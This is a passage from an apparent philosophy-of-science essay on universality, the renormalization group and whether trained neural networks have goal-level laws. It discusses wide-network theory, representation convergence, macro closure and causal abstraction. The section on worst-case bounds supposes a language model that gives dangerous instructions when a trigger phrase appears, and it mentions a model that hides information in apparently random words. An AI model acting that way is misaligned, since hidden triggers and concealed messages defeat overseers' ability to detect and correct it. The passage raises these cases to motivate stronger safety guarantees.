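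The result fails if the two numbers in each pair are always equal. Their sum is then twice either one, so numbers that start with two possible values still have only two after any number of steps. The result also requires a finite variance. For example, if a lighthouse beam stops at random angles, it hits a long, straight coast at distant points so often that the variance of the positions is infinite. If we add pairs of these positions and divide by √2, the distribution gets wider at every step and never becomes a bell curve. If we divide by 2 instead, it stays the same. The lighthouse distribution is therefore also a fixed point, but of a different rescaling, and it has its own universality class.

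### Relevant and irrelevant parameters

Near a fixed point, a system's deviations from it grow or shrink in the same way. As Franklin (2018), in *On the Renormalisation Group Explanation of Universality*, sets it out, suitable combinations *u* of the parameters obey

new *u* = *b*ʸ × old *u*

where *b* is the rescaling factor. If *y* is positive, the deviation grows and physicists call it relevant. If *y* is negative, it fades and they call it irrelevant. If *y* is zero, it is marginal and needs closer study. For the sums, *b* = 2 and *y* = 1 − *k*/2, so the mean is relevant, the variance is marginal and everything after that is irrelevant.

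In a magnet, the external magnetic field and the distance from the critical temperature are both relevant, so an experimenter has to tune them, much as we had to remove the mean. This is why universality appears only near the critical point. Interactions between second neighbours are irrelevant if they are not too strong.

The same reasoning gives the exponents. Suppose that rescaling by *b* multiplies the distance from the critical temperature, *t*, by *b*ʸ. It also strengthens the magnetization *M*, because a majority vote exaggerates a slight overall lean. If it does so by a factor of *b*ˣ, then

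*M*(*t*) = *M*(*b*ʸ*t*)/*b*ˣ

We can keep rescaling until *b*ʸ*t* = 1. At that point *b* = *t*^(−1/*y*), so

*M*(*t*) = *t*^(*x*/*y*) × *M*(1)

and β = *x*/*y*. Both *x* and *y* belong to the fixed point, so every material that flows to it has the same β. The factor *M*(1) varies from one material to another, as does the critical temperature. For the Ising model on a flat grid, *x* = 1/8 and *y* = 1, which gives β = 1/8, the exact value for that model.

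To see how dimension comes in, physicists average the order parameter over small regions and write it as φ. They then write the energy as a sum of terms in φ², φ⁴, φ⁶ and so on. Odd powers drop out because, without an outside field, the energy stays the same when every arrow flips. Franklin quotes the rule that the term with power *p* is relevant if

*p* − *d*(*p* − 2)/2 > 0

In three dimensions this gives 1 for φ⁴, which matters, and −1 for φ⁸, which fades. The φ⁶ term gives 0, and a finer calculation shows that it fades too. In five dimensions even φ⁴ gives −1, so it fades and the older averaging theory gives the right exponents. Saatsi and Reutlinger note that this theory is typically right about the exponents above four dimensions.

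### Batterman's two questions

In 2000 Batterman argued that universality is a form of multiple realizability, and that the renormalization group therefore solves Fodor's puzzle. His argument starts from an ambiguity in asking why a pattern occurs. Rainbows always have the same colour spacing and relative brightness, although the drops differ in size and shape between showers. We can ask why a particular rainbow looks as it does, and the answer may mention the drops in that shower. We can also ask why rainbows in such different showers look alike. Batterman thinks that answering the first question for every rainbow would still not answer the second.

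Franklin makes the same distinction with a traveller who finds that in every house she visits, the youngest child sleeps with its head lower than its feet. One family says this will make the child taller, another that it will make the child more intelligent, and another that it keeps the child's head cool. Each explanation might be true of that family, but she still wants to know why all the families do it.

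The second answer also covers cases we have not calculated, as the coins and dice show. We could calculate the exact chances for 1,024 coins and, separately, for 1,024 dice, and see that the results agree. But we could not tell from those calculations what to expect from a loaded die. We can tell from the factor 2^(1 − *k*/2), because it applies to any independent numbers with finite cumulants.

This is also a reply to Kim. Evidence about jadeite does not support conclusions about nephrite unless we have a reason to think their differences do not affect the property in question. For critical exponents, physicists have such a reason, so a measurement on xenon supports a prediction for neon. They can also use a new fluid's dimension, order parameter and range of forces to check whether it belongs to the class, without measuring its exponent first. This avoids the circularity that Putnam noticed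 in the case of thirst, where people pick out the thirsty animals partly by their similar behaviour.

### Do the shared features do the explaining?

Physicists in the 1920s devised the Ising model to explain magnetism, and it mostly failed. Its arrows contradict the quantum mechanics of real magnets and look nothing like a fluid, yet the model gives the right exponents for both. In 2014 Batterman and Collin Rice called such a caricature a minimal model. They argued that it explains because the renormalization group shows that it is in the same universality class as the real systems, not because it represents them accurately. On their view, a good explanation has to answer three questions: why the features the systems share are necessary for the behaviour, why all their other details are irrelevant, and why such different systems share those features.

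Marc Lange and Alexander Reutlinger replied that this is an ordinary explanation by common features. Fluids and the Ising model have the same exponents because they share a dimension and a symmetry. *Minimal Models and the Generalized Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation* (2018) adds that the renormalization group cannot answer the three questions by itself, and that a minimal model can explain without those answers.

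Batterman agrees that the systems share these features but asks why they are the important ones. Fluids and magnets also share having mass, and nobody thinks that this fixes their exponents. Franklin seems right that a common explanation must identify the shared features and also show that they are sufficient for the shared behaviour. Coins and dice both have finite variance, but this explains the bell curve only together with the calculation showing that the other cumulants fade. That calculation doesn't apply to the lighthouse, which lacks finite variance. Lange and Reutlinger are therefore right that the explanation relies on common features, though listing them is not enough, as Batterman argues.

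Franklin raises a more damaging question, whether physicists have carried out the demonstration, because they apply the block method to only one representative model per class. Nobody writes down separate microscopic descriptions of xenon, neon and a magnet and follows all three to the same fixed point, so the method leaves open why xenon should share the Ising model's exponents. Franklin prefers the version with φ because it covers any system whose order parameter has the right symmetry and dimension, though he admits that, in practice, nobody can write out the irrelevant terms that distinguish one real material from another. Batterman answers that the version with φ starts from a description that already leaves out the atoms and has the symmetry built in. He thinks this assumes universality, and that only calculations like the block method can justify starting there.

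Each has found a gap in the other's preferred method. The block method starts near the atomic scale but covers few materials, while the version with φ covers many but starts at a larger scale. The exponents from the φ version still match the measured ones closely, which is good evidence that real materials lie where the theory places them in the space of descriptions. A science without such precise measurements would have less evidence to rely on if it could not place its own systems in that space.

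### Infinite systems and reduction

Batterman thinks universality counts against reduction, or at least against the idea that fundamental theory explains everything. The fixed point requires an infinite correlation length, and so an infinite system, but a kettle is finite. If the explanation needs the fixed point, it seems to rely on something that the theory of finite collections of atoms excludes.

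The philosophers Jeremy Butterfield and Nazim Bouatta agree with Batterman that universality is essentially multiple realizability, but they think it is compatible with reduction in Ernest Nagel's sense, in which one deduces the higher-level theory from the lower-level one with the help of bridge laws. The coin example supports them, because we derived the bell curve from the properties of individual tosses, and that derivation is still a reduction even though dice lead to the same curve.

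Saatsi and Reutlinger accept, for the sake of argument, that physicists cannot do without the fixed points. They reply that fixed points are indispensable as mathematical instruments for finding out how exponents depend on dimension and symmetry, and that using them doesn't require believing that infinitely large systems exist. Similarly, no finite number of coins in the sums gives an exact bell curve, but the factors in the table are exact after every step. Franklin (2019), in *Universality Reduced*, defends a middle position. He argues that lower-level physics can explain why a critical system looks the same at every scale, which is the main assumption behind the explanation, but he thinks we should still keep the higher-level explanation.

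A goal-level law could have the same status, following from facts about weights and training and still better explaining why networks with different weights behave alike. This would not show that goals are causes. Reutlinger earlier classed renormalization group explanations as non-causal because they rely heavily on mathematics. Sullivan (2019) doubts this in *Universality caused*. Arithmetic alone explains why three children cannot share 23 whole strawberries equally. We also use mathematics to explain how one billiard ball moves another, but there the mathematics represents a collision. Sullivan thinks that nobody has given a good reason to treat renormalization group explanations like the strawberry example.

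### What the explanation needs elsewhere

The word "universality" is now used well beyond the study of critical points. *Modeling Multiscale Patterns* defines a universality class as a set of systems that behave similarly despite physical differences that may be drastic, and describes how modellers explain patterns by finding a simple model in the same class as many real systems. *Universality and Modeling Limiting Behaviors* justifies explaining with idealized models on the grounds that they belong to the same class as the systems they model. James Ladyman and Don Ross used the renormalization group to argue that the causes studied by the special sciences are explanatorily emergent, meaning roughly that lower-level science cannot explain them. Reutlinger (2017), in *Are causal facts really explanatorily emergent?*, accepts that there are such causes but rejects the argument.

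On the loose definition, all mousetraps form a universality class, and so do all pieces of jade. Putting systems in a class explains nothing unless someone has shown why their differences do not matter. To show this in another field, a researcher would need:

1. a space of descriptions that includes the real systems, with the differences between them as parameters;
2. a coarse-graining step that preserves the behaviour of interest and applies again to its own result;
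3. a demonstration that most of the differences shrink at each step, and a list of those that do not;
4. enough steps for the shrinking to matter, since two rounds of adding pairs only halve a distribution's lopsidedness.

The third requirement is the most likely to fail. Training does not coarse-grain anything, but we can track deviations in the same way in the two-weight network that scored red and green objects. With a learning rate of 0.05, each training step multiplies the error in *a* + *b* by 0.8, so about a tenth of it is left after ten steps, while *a* − *b* keeps its initial value from the seed. Adding the penalty on large weights at λ = 0.1 multiplies *a* − *b* by 0.99 at each step, so less than 1% of the seed's influence remains after 500 steps.

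## Whether trained networks show universality

The renormalization group lets physicists predict the critical exponent of a fluid that nobody has measured, because it shows which atomic details stop mattering at large scales. If the differences between two training runs similarly stopped mattering, testing one network would support predictions about another. Mathematicians have proved something close to this for very wide networks, but the clearest results apply to networks before training.

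### Very wide networks before training

Engineers start training from random weights. If a network has *n* units in its last hidden layer, its output for a given picture is then a sum of random contributions:

*y* = (*v*₁*h*₁ + *v*₂*h*₂ + … + *v*ₙ*h*ₙ)/√*n*

Here *h*ᵢ is the activation of one unit and *v*ᵢ is its output weight, with mean 0 and variance 1. The sum has the same form as the totals of coins and dice, so in a wide network the outputs from different seeds follow a bell curve. This holds whether the program draws each output weight from a bell curve or sets it to +1 or −1 with equal probability. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) surveys work that describes departures from the bell curve as a series of terms, in which the term of order *r* shrinks as 1/*n*^(*r*/2 − 1). In a layer of 1,024 units, the fourth-order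 term therefore shrinks by a factor of 1,024, as the fourth cumulant of the coins did after ten rounds of adding pairs.

The variance of the weights still affects how signals pass through the network. Suppose the weights in every layer have variance *c*/*n*, and φ replaces negative numbers with zero. Each layer then multiplies the average squared size of the signal by *c*/2. If *c* is 2, this average stays the same at any depth. If *c* is 1.8, it falls to 0.5% of its original value after fifty layers, and if *c* is 2.2, it grows 117-fold. More generally, the variances of the weights and biases (constants that a network adds to its sums) determine which of two phases a deep network is in. In the ordered phase, different pictures produce almost the same activations in late layers, while in the chaotic phase, nearly identical pictures produce very different ones. Engineers choose variances near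 the boundary between the two phases.

A few variances are enough to describe the statistics of networks with millions of random weights, but these statistics describe the spread across seeds. We can calculate how often an untrained network will score a red gem above a green one without knowing whether the network from seed 7 will.

### Training with and without new features

The effect of training on a very wide network depends on how engineers scale its output. If they divide the sum by √*n*, as above, each weight barely moves, but together these movements change the output a lot. This is called lazy training. The hidden activations for any picture stay almost the same, so the network can only recombine the features that its random initial weights provided. Training is then equivalent to a form of linear regression, which theorists can solve, but it cannot turn a unit that responds weakly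 to yellow into one that responds strongly to it.

If engineers divide by *n* instead, the weights have to change more to produce the same output, and the hidden activations change too. Theorists call this the rich regime. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* reproduces an experiment that shows the difference. A network with 200 hidden units learned to imitate a smaller network with three. When the experimenters multiplied the large network's output by 0.1, its weights grew and clustered around the directions of the smaller network's three units. When they multiplied the output by 30, the weights hardly changed, although the error still fell.

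Once the weights have clustered, they are no longer independent, so the argument from sums of independent numbers does not apply to them. Theorists can still describe the population of units by a probability distribution and ignore individual units. One practical result is that, with the right scaling, the best learning rate for a small network is close to the best one for a much wider network, so engineers can tune it on small models using less compute. Nobody has shown that goals carry over from small networks to large ones in the same way.

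### A renormalization group for learning curves

Physicists have also tried to apply the renormalization group itself to trained networks. Early work treated each layer as a coarse-graining step, but according to *Wilsonian Renormalization of Neural Network Gaussian Processes* (2024), it had not produced analytic predictions of how well networks generalize. Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel (2025), in *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*, coarse-grained the learned function instead. They broke it down into patterns, called modes, and numbered these from the easiest to learn to the hardest. The strength λₖ of mode *k* falls as a power of *k*. After training on *P* examples with noise level κ, the fraction of mode *k* that an infinitely wide network learns is

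λₖ/(λₖ + κ/*P*)

For example, let λₖ = 1/*k*² and κ = 1. With 10,000 examples, the network learns 99% of mode 10, half of mode 100 and 1% of mode 1,000. With 40,000 examples, it learns half of mode 200.

The coarse-graining step removes the highest modes, which the network has not learned. The rescaling step renumbers the rest to fill the original range. Repeating the two steps shows which corrections to the infinitely wide network grow and which fade, including some that come from the finite width of real networks. With enough training data, networks with different corrections approach the same fixed point, so their errors fall in nearly the same way as the data increases.

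This is the closest parallel to critical phenomena so far, since it has a flow, a fixed point and a list of relevant and irrelevant corrections. However, it covers only networks close to the infinitely wide limit, and it predicts their average error. Peraza Coppola and colleagues also note that neural network researchers, unlike physicists, have no agreed definition of scale or method of coarse-graining.

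### What learning mechanics predicts

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* proposes a theory called learning mechanics, which would predict what happens in training much as mechanics predicts motion. As evidence that very different networks have something in common, the paper notes that convolutional networks, whose units each respond to a small patch of a picture, and transformers, the architecture behind most language models, classify pictures about equally well when given the same computing power, data and training recipe. On its own, this is weak evidence, because engineers develop both types for accuracy. It is more surprising that two image generators, which turn random noise into pictures, produce nearly identical pictures from the same noise even when their architectures differ.

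The paper suggests that such agreement may come from the data. Word frequencies follow a similar power law in many languages, and many kinds of image and sound share statistical patterns. If networks agree because of their data, we should expect them to agree on whatever the data determine. The maze agent's training data did not determine whether it should seek yellow things or lines.

Some of the quantities in learning mechanics follow simple laws. The error of a large network on new examples falls as a power law in the amount of computation, the amount of data and the size of the network, although nobody can yet reliably predict the exponents in advance. Another quantity is sharpness, which measures how steeply the error curves around the current weights. Along one direction in the space of weights, the error near a minimum is roughly *sw*²/2, where *w* is the distance from the minimum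 and *s* is the sharpness. A step with learning rate η changes *w* to

(1 − η*s*) × *w*

If the sharpness *s* is larger than 2/η, where η is the learning rate, each step overshoots by more than the last. In experiments with three architectures on small photographs, the sharpness rose during training until it reached about 2/η and then stayed there. With a learning rate of 0.05, 2/η is 40.

These laws describe averages over many examples or a summary of the whole network. The paper explicitly favours accurate predictions of average behaviour over rigorous worst-case bounds. It assigns the study of a model's goals to a separate "psychology" of deep learning, and places the study of internal mechanisms between that and learning mechanics.

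### Why rare behaviour needs a worst-case bound

Suppose a language model gives dangerous instructions in one conversation in a million, and its error is 10 in those conversations and 2 in all others. The rare conversations raise the average error by 0.000008, which is too little to see on a plot. A test of ten thousand random conversations would have a 99% chance of containing no example. But if people start ten million conversations a day, about ten a day will contain dangerous instructions. If a particular phrase triggers the behaviour, someone who knows the phrase can trigger it whenever they like, and the average over ordinary conversations doesn't measure how often that person would succeed.

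The same problem arises when we simplify a network. Suppose we leave 1,000 small components out of our description, and each can change the difference between two moves' scores by 0.002 in either direction. If their signs are random, their total effect is typically about 0.002 × √1,000, or 0.06, which we could safely ignore when the scores differ by 0.5. But if some input makes all 1,000 push toward the lower-scoring move, they add up to 2 and reverse the decision. The estimate of 0.06 relied on independence, as the results about sums of coins did.

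Greenspan and colleagues therefore want interpretability tools that guarantee separation of scales, meaning that once we know the coarse description, changes to the details we left out cannot alter a chosen behaviour by more than a stated amount, ε. They give examples of how this separation can fail, such as a model that hides information in apparently random words. A strict bound on the effect of everything left out would be ideal, but they think researchers can reasonably achieve only a probabilistic one. That would be much better than an average error rate, though its value would depend on whether the probabilities still held for inputs chosen to cause trouble.

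Their paper is a research agenda, and no such guarantee exists yet for a large model. Researchers would first have to decide what to coarse-grain. The scale might be the length of text that a feature depends on in a language model, or the amount of noise left in the picture in an image generator. The rule for rescaling is also unknown. Greenspan and colleagues see no fundamental reason why the space of networks should have fixed points. Even if fixed points exist, they note, it is unclear how close to one a network must be to belong to its universality class, or whether the network would stay in that class with further training.

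They also warn about what physicists call "dangerously irrelevant" features, which shrink under coarse-graining but still have a decisive effect on large-scale behaviour.

### Do different networks come to represent the world alike?

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that networks' internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality as the networks become more capable. They found that the better a language model was, the more similar its representations of captions were to vision models' representations of the matching pictures, although the two types of model had trained on different data.

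One way to measure this is to compare neighbours in a set of, for example, 1,000 captioned pictures. A picture's neighbours are the ten others with the most similar activations in the vision model, and a caption's neighbours are the ten others with the most similar activations in the language model. One then counts how many of each picture's neighbours have captions that are also neighbours of its own caption. Two unrelated models would share about 1% of their neighbours (10/999). Global measures compare the similarities between all pairs of pictures with those between all pairs of captions. A common one, centered kernel alignment (CKA), is 1 if the two sets of similarities match perfectly.

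*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger networks can seem more alike by chance. If the activations are unrelated random numbers and there are 1,000 pictures, the similarity score CKA is about 0.09 for two networks with 100 units each and about 0.5 for two with 1,000. Depth has a similar effect because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs of layers, and two with 48 have 2,304, so the highest score tends to be higher for the deeper models even if they have nothing in common.

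To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions among the pictures and recomputed the scores, including the search for the best pair of layers. They repeated this many times to find a threshold that chance rarely exceeds, and set that threshold as the new zero. A raw score of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.25, for example, becomes 0.07. After this correction, the growth in global similarity largely disappeared. The models still agreed on which items were neighbours, but not on how far apart the neighbours were.

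Other researchers dispute how much this weakens the hypothesis. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the correction can itself remove the global trend when applied to the highest score over layers, so global convergence remains an open question. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what the representations converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that some apparent agreement may reflect spurious correlations, and that a stronger hypothesis would have to consider how a model uses its representations to perform a task.

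This last point matters most for goals, because networks that represent the world in the same way can have different goals. The two small networks that scored coloured objects received the same red and green values, so they represented every object identically, yet one scored red objects higher and the other green ones. Comparing their representations would not have revealed this difference. A more relevant test would look at agents that represent the effects of their actions, but according to *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026), researchers have hardly explored this case.

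### Hard tasks leave few solutions

In 2024, Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins offered a simple explanation for convergence, the contravariance principle. The harder the task, the fewer networks of a given size can solve it, so any two that do are more likely to be similar. Networks that differ in the wrong way fail at the task, so the explanation does not rely on averaging out any detail.

The two-weight network is a small example. Training on yellow objects fixed only the sum *a* + *b*, at 1. If the engineers add a pure red object with a correct score of 0.8, zero error also requires *a* = 0.8. Then *b* = 0.2 for every seed, and all the networks agree about every mixture of red and green.

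*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) turned the principle into theorems. It distinguishes two ways in which layers of two networks can match. In weak alignment, we can calculate one layer's activations from the other's with a linear formula plus a constant. In strong alignment, individual units match one to one, apart from their scale. Weak alignment does not seem to guarantee strong alignment, since each network could mix the same information differently among its units.

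For networks that replace negative sums with zero, Yamins and Nayebi showed why this freedom disappears. Each unit's response has a kink at the point where its sum crosses zero. A linear formula cannot create or remove a kink, so if two networks align weakly both before and after this step, their kinks must be in the same places. This applies only to units that the task actually uses, meaning that the inputs push their sums to both sides of zero and the next layer gives them some weight. Let *m* be the smallest number of such units with which a network of this design can do the task, and let *d* be the number of units in the layer. Then

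share of units that match ≥ *m*/*d*

In a layer of 100 units, the theorem guarantees that at least 80 match if the task needs at least 80, but only 10 if the task needs only 10. According to another theorem, if two networks align at the final layer and have no redundant units, their earlier layers must also align, apart from rare exceptions.

These theorems are also relevant to the dispute over similarity scores. Yamins and Nayebi point out that two networks can have the same units but different numbers of copies of each, which may make their CKA score low. A raw score can therefore understate similarity as well as overstate it.

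Cao and Yamins conclude that convergence is probably inevitable for minimal solutions to sufficiently hard tasks. They leave it to future work to test whether real networks are minimal and whether training avoids the exceptions. Large networks often have more units than they need, so it is doubtful that they are minimal. Rosenberg's expectation that the number of solutions grows with complexity may fit such networks better. He was thinking of evolution, which can add new structures, whereas Cao and Yamins hold the size of the network fixed.

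The theorems also don't cover inputs outside the task. Two networks trained only on yellow objects could satisfy every condition and still respond differently to red ones. On this account, harder and more varied training should make goals more uniform, but only for the distinctions the training includes. If we gave the two-weight network a third weight for shape, adding the red object would determine its response to colour, but its response to shape would still depend on the seed.

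### Could a goal be a universal quantity?

To treat a goal as physicists treat a critical exponent, we would need a scale, a flow and evidence that the flow preserves goals. Choosing a scale is harder than it looks. The most developed proposal orders patterns by how strongly they show up in the training data, and we can apply this to the two-weight network by rewriting its score as

*ar* + *bg* = (*a* + *b*)(*r* + *g*)/2 + (*a* − *b*)(*r* − *g*)/2

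The first term depends on brightness and the second on the difference between red and green. In the training data, *r* − *g* is always zero, so a procedure that discards the weakest patterns discards the second term first. The remaining description, (*r* + *g*)/2, is exact for every training object, but it loses the preference we wanted to know about. It gives red and green objects the same score of 0.5, although neither trained network did so.

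We could avoid this by requiring the coarse description to preserve behaviour towards red and green objects too. The preference would then count as relevant, and the procedure would keep it. But we would have to suspect that colour mattered before we could add that requirement. In the maze agent's case, somebody had to think of putting a yellow gem and a red line in the same maze.

Training cannot serve as the flow, because some differences between seeds survive it, as *a* − *b* did. A harmless difference can also survive. In a network with two weights in a row, so that *y* = *vwx*, training in very small steps never changes *v*² − *w*², because each step alters both squares by the same amount. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* describes similar conserved quantities in larger networks. A difference in *v*² − *w*² is harmless because only the product *vw* affects the output,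 and many pairs of weights have the same product. But *a* − *b* determines which object the network prefers, so how long a difference lasts doesn't show whether it matters.

Researchers have mostly measured error, sharpness and the similarity of representations. A direct test would start with many maze agents trained from different seeds, some of which prefer yellow things and some lines. Researchers would simplify each agent step by step, without using its choices in mazes that contain both a yellow gem and a red line, and check after each step whether it still made the same choices in those mazes. If the choices survived while most other differences between the agents disappeared, there would be some reason to call the goal a universal quantity. If the choices changed as soon as researchers removed the patterns that contribute least to training performance, predicting an agent's goal would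 require details that the simplification leaves out.

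## Conditions for a goal-level law

Simplifying a set of maze agents step by step would show whether their preference for yellow things or for lines remains after the other differences between them are gone. To decide whether a statement about that preference is a law, we also need to know how much detail it may leave out, in which mazes it has to hold, and how large an error we can accept. Philosophers, mathematicians and interpretability researchers have each answered part of this question.

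### When lower-level detail stops mattering

Woodward (2023), in *Batter(man)ing Fundamentalism*, calls a theory autonomous to the extent that it can explain its phenomena without information from another theory. He makes this precise with a condition that he calls conditional irrelevance. Let *U* be a higher-level variable, *L* the lower-level variables, and *E* the effect we want to explain. *L* is irrelevant to *E*, conditional on *U*, if three things hold:

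1. Changing *U* changes *E*.
2. Changing *L* can change *E*.
3. Once we fix the value of *U*, any further change to *L* that leaves *U* at that value makes no difference to *E*.

For the maze agent, *U* is its goal, *L* is its microstate, and *E* is the object it goes to in a given maze. The third requirement means that if we replaced the agent's weights with those of any other agent with the same goal, it would still go to the same object. The first requirement excludes empty descriptions such as "has weights", which stays true however the weights change but doesn't predict the agent's moves.

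Autonomy in this sense comes in degrees. The Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, need no molecular detail beyond a few numbers, such as the viscosity. The classical theory of dilute gases accounts for much of their behaviour but fails for specific heats (the heat that warms a given amount of gas by one degree), where physicists need quantum mechanics. A goal-level theory might similarly need a few numbers from the microstate. Suppose a network with thousands of weights scores objects by *ar* + *bg*, where *r* and *g* are an object's red and green values, *a* and *b* are each totals over many weights, and training has fixed *a* + *b* at 1. We cannot tell from "seeks yellow things" whether this network prefers red or green, but we can if we also know *a*.

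Whether detail matters also depends on the effect being explained. Two agents with different weights might always go to the same object but take different numbers of steps to reach it. Given the goal, their weights would then be irrelevant to which object they choose but relevant to how long the route is. Woodward adds that a higher-level theory has to be correct only up to an acceptable approximation. His definition provides no way to find the right higher-level variables. The renormalization group provides a way for some problems in physics, and he leaves open whether other methods could do so elsewhere.

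### A chain with four states

Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, developed an exact version for systems that change step by step, using computer software as their model. When a program runs *c* = *a* + *b*, the value of *c* depends on the values of *a* and *b* and not on what the electrons in the chip are doing. They asked when a natural system has a higher-level description that is self-contained in the same way.

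The corridor network had four patterns of activation, of which A and B realized the goal "seek coin" and C and D realized "seek wall". Suppose the network now moves between these patterns at random, with the following probabilities at each step:

| Pattern now | Goal now | Next A | Next B | Next C | Next D | Total chance that the next goal is "seek coin" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Seek coin | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
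| B | Seek coin | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| C | Seek wall | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| D | Seek wall | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The rows for A and B differ, but both add up to a 0.9 chance of keeping the goal "seek coin". We can therefore forget the patterns and write a law for the goals alone, in which a coin-seeking network keeps its goal with probability 0.9 and a wall-seeking one changes to "seek coin" with probability 0.2. The law also works further ahead. The chance that a coin-seeking network will be seeking the coin two steps later is

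0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83

whether it starts in A or in B.

If one row is changed so that B leads to A with probability 0.2, to B with 0.4, to C with 0.3 and to D with 0.1, a network in B keeps the goal "seek coin" with probability 0.6, while a network in A still keeps it with probability 0.9. The chance that a network seeks the coin two steps later is 0.74 from A and 0.50 from B. "Coin-seeking networks keep their goal" no longer has a probability of its own, because the figure depends on how often each pattern occurs, as Sober warned. The probability is 0.75 if A and B are equally common and 0.87 if nine networks in ten are in A. Watching the goals for longer hardly helps. After a long run of coin-seeking, the best forecast from the goals alone settles at about 0.76, while the forecast from the pattern is 0.9 for A and 0.6 for B.

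Macro closure is the property that the first chain has and the second lacks. A higher-level description has it if its own states predict its future as well as the microstate does. Rosas and colleagues write this as

*I*(microstates so far; future goals | goals so far) = 0

where *I* is mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing improves our predictions of another. In words, someone who already knows the history of the goals would learn nothing more about the future goals from the microstates. In the second chain, if A and B are equally likely, knowing the pattern of a coin-seeking network gives about 0.09 bits of extra information about its next goal.

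The first chain is also lumpable. A Markov chain is a random process whose next state depends only on its present state. If we merge some of its states into classes, the sequence of classes usually stops being a Markov chain, because earlier classes give extra information about the current state. A chain is strongly lumpable if the merged sequence is a Markov chain with the same transition probabilities however the process starts. This holds exactly when any two states in the same class have the same total probability of moving to each class. For chains with stable long-run statistics, Rosas and colleagues prove that strong lumpability guarantees macro closure. They also note that lumpability is rare. If we choose transition probabilities at random, two states will almost never have the same totals.

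### Why some systems have closed descriptions

Rosas and colleagues examined several systems in which closure can be explained. In the Ehrenfest model, a gas of *n* molecules fills two connected chambers. At each step, a randomly chosen molecule moves to the other chamber with probability *q*. If the left chamber contains *z* molecules, that number falls by one with probability *qz*/*n* and rises by one with probability *q*(*n* − *z*)/*n*. With 40 molecules, 30 of them on the left, and *q* = 0.5, these probabilities are 0.375 and 0.125. The prediction is the same for all of the roughly 848 million ways to choose which 30 molecules are on the left, because every molecule obeys the same rule.

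Another of their examples is a neural network. A Hopfield network stores memories as patterns of neurons that are on (+1) or off (−1). To store one pattern *p* in *n* neurons, engineers set the weight between neurons *i* and *j* to *p*ᵢ*p*ⱼ/*n*. If *X*ᵢ is the present state of neuron *i*, the total input to neuron *j* is

(*p*₁*p*ⱼ*X*₁ + *p*₂*p*ⱼ*X*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*p*ⱼ*X*ₙ)/*n* = *p*ⱼ*Z*

where *Z* = (*p*₁*X*₁ + … + *p*ₙ*X*ₙ)/*n* is the overlap between the present state and the memory. The probability that a neuron turns on depends only on its input, so *Z* is all we need to predict the next step. For instance, if 10 of 100 neurons differ from the memory, *Z* is 0.8, whichever 10 they are. About 17 trillion different states therefore have the same future, as far as the overlap is concerned. With several memories, the network needs one overlap for each.

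This network is closed because engineers chose its weights by a formula that contains the memories. Gradient descent sets the maze agent's weights, however, and no formula guarantees that a description in terms of yellow and lines is closed. Researchers would have to test whether it is, and Rosas and colleagues acknowledge that their method is hard to apply to data from large systems.

### A regularity that disappears when someone intervenes

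A sequence of goals can look lawful even when its description is not closed. In an example adapted from one of Rosas and colleagues' counterexamples, states 1 and 2 realize "seek coin" and states 3 and 4 realize "seek wall". The next goal is always "seek coin" from states 1 and 3, and always "seek wall" from states 2 and 4. Each of the next goal's two states is equally likely.

If all four states are equally likely at the start, the network will seek the coin next with probability one half, whatever its current goal, and knowing its past goals would not improve this prediction. But anyone who can see the current state can predict the next goal with certainty. The chain is only weakly lumpable, which means that the merged sequence of goals is a Markov chain for at least one starting distribution but not for all of them.

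The difference matters to an engineer who wants to control the network. If she gives it the goal "seek coin" by putting it in state 1, it will still have that goal at the next step, but if she does so by putting it in state 2, it will switch to "seek wall". Setting the goal to "seek coin" therefore has no single effect, even though the statistics of the undisturbed process are regular. Strong lumpability excludes such cases because it must hold for every starting point, including those the undisturbed process never produces.

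### Closure for some inputs and not for others

Rosas and colleagues' chains run by themselves, but a network also receives inputs. Each input can have its own table of probabilities, and closure may hold for one table and fail for another:

| Pattern | Chance of keeping "seek coin" in a wide corridor | Chance of keeping "seek coin" in a narrow corridor |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.6 |

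If every training corridor is wide, the goal-level law is exact over the training distribution, so nothing in the training record would suggest that A and B differ. Even a test with a few narrow corridors might not reveal the difference, because rare errors barely change an average. Greenspan and colleagues ask for guaranteed separation of scales for the same reason.

For a goal that sits in the weights, closure needs a different formulation. The maze agent's preference for yellow does not change from one step to the next, and Rosas and colleagues show that any constant quantity is closed, since its past already determines its future. Predicting that the agent will still prefer yellow tomorrow is therefore no achievement. What has to be closed is its behaviour, given the goal and the situation:

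Pr(move | microstate, *S*) = Pr(move | *G*, *S*)

for every microstate that realizes the goal *G* and every situation *S* in a stated range. Agents that rely on red values and agents that rely on green values might satisfy this for every yellow object in every layout and fail it for a red one.

### Matching interventions in a network and a simpler model

Macro closure compares predictions. Causal abstraction compares the effects of interventions, so it also applies to a goal that researchers change by editing a network. It starts from two causal models, each a set of variables with a rule that computes every variable from others. A neural network is such a model, with activations as its variables. A goal-level law is a much smaller one, with variables for the goal, the situation and the behaviour. In Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*,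 the requirement is

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

The symbols have the following meanings:

- L is the low-level model, here the network, and H is the high-level model.
- *i* is an intervention on the network, such as overwriting two activations, and Lᵢ is the network with that change in place.
- Run computes the value of every variable in a model.
- τ (tau) translates the network's values into values of the high-level variables.
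- ω (omega) translates the intervention on the network into an intervention on the high-level model.

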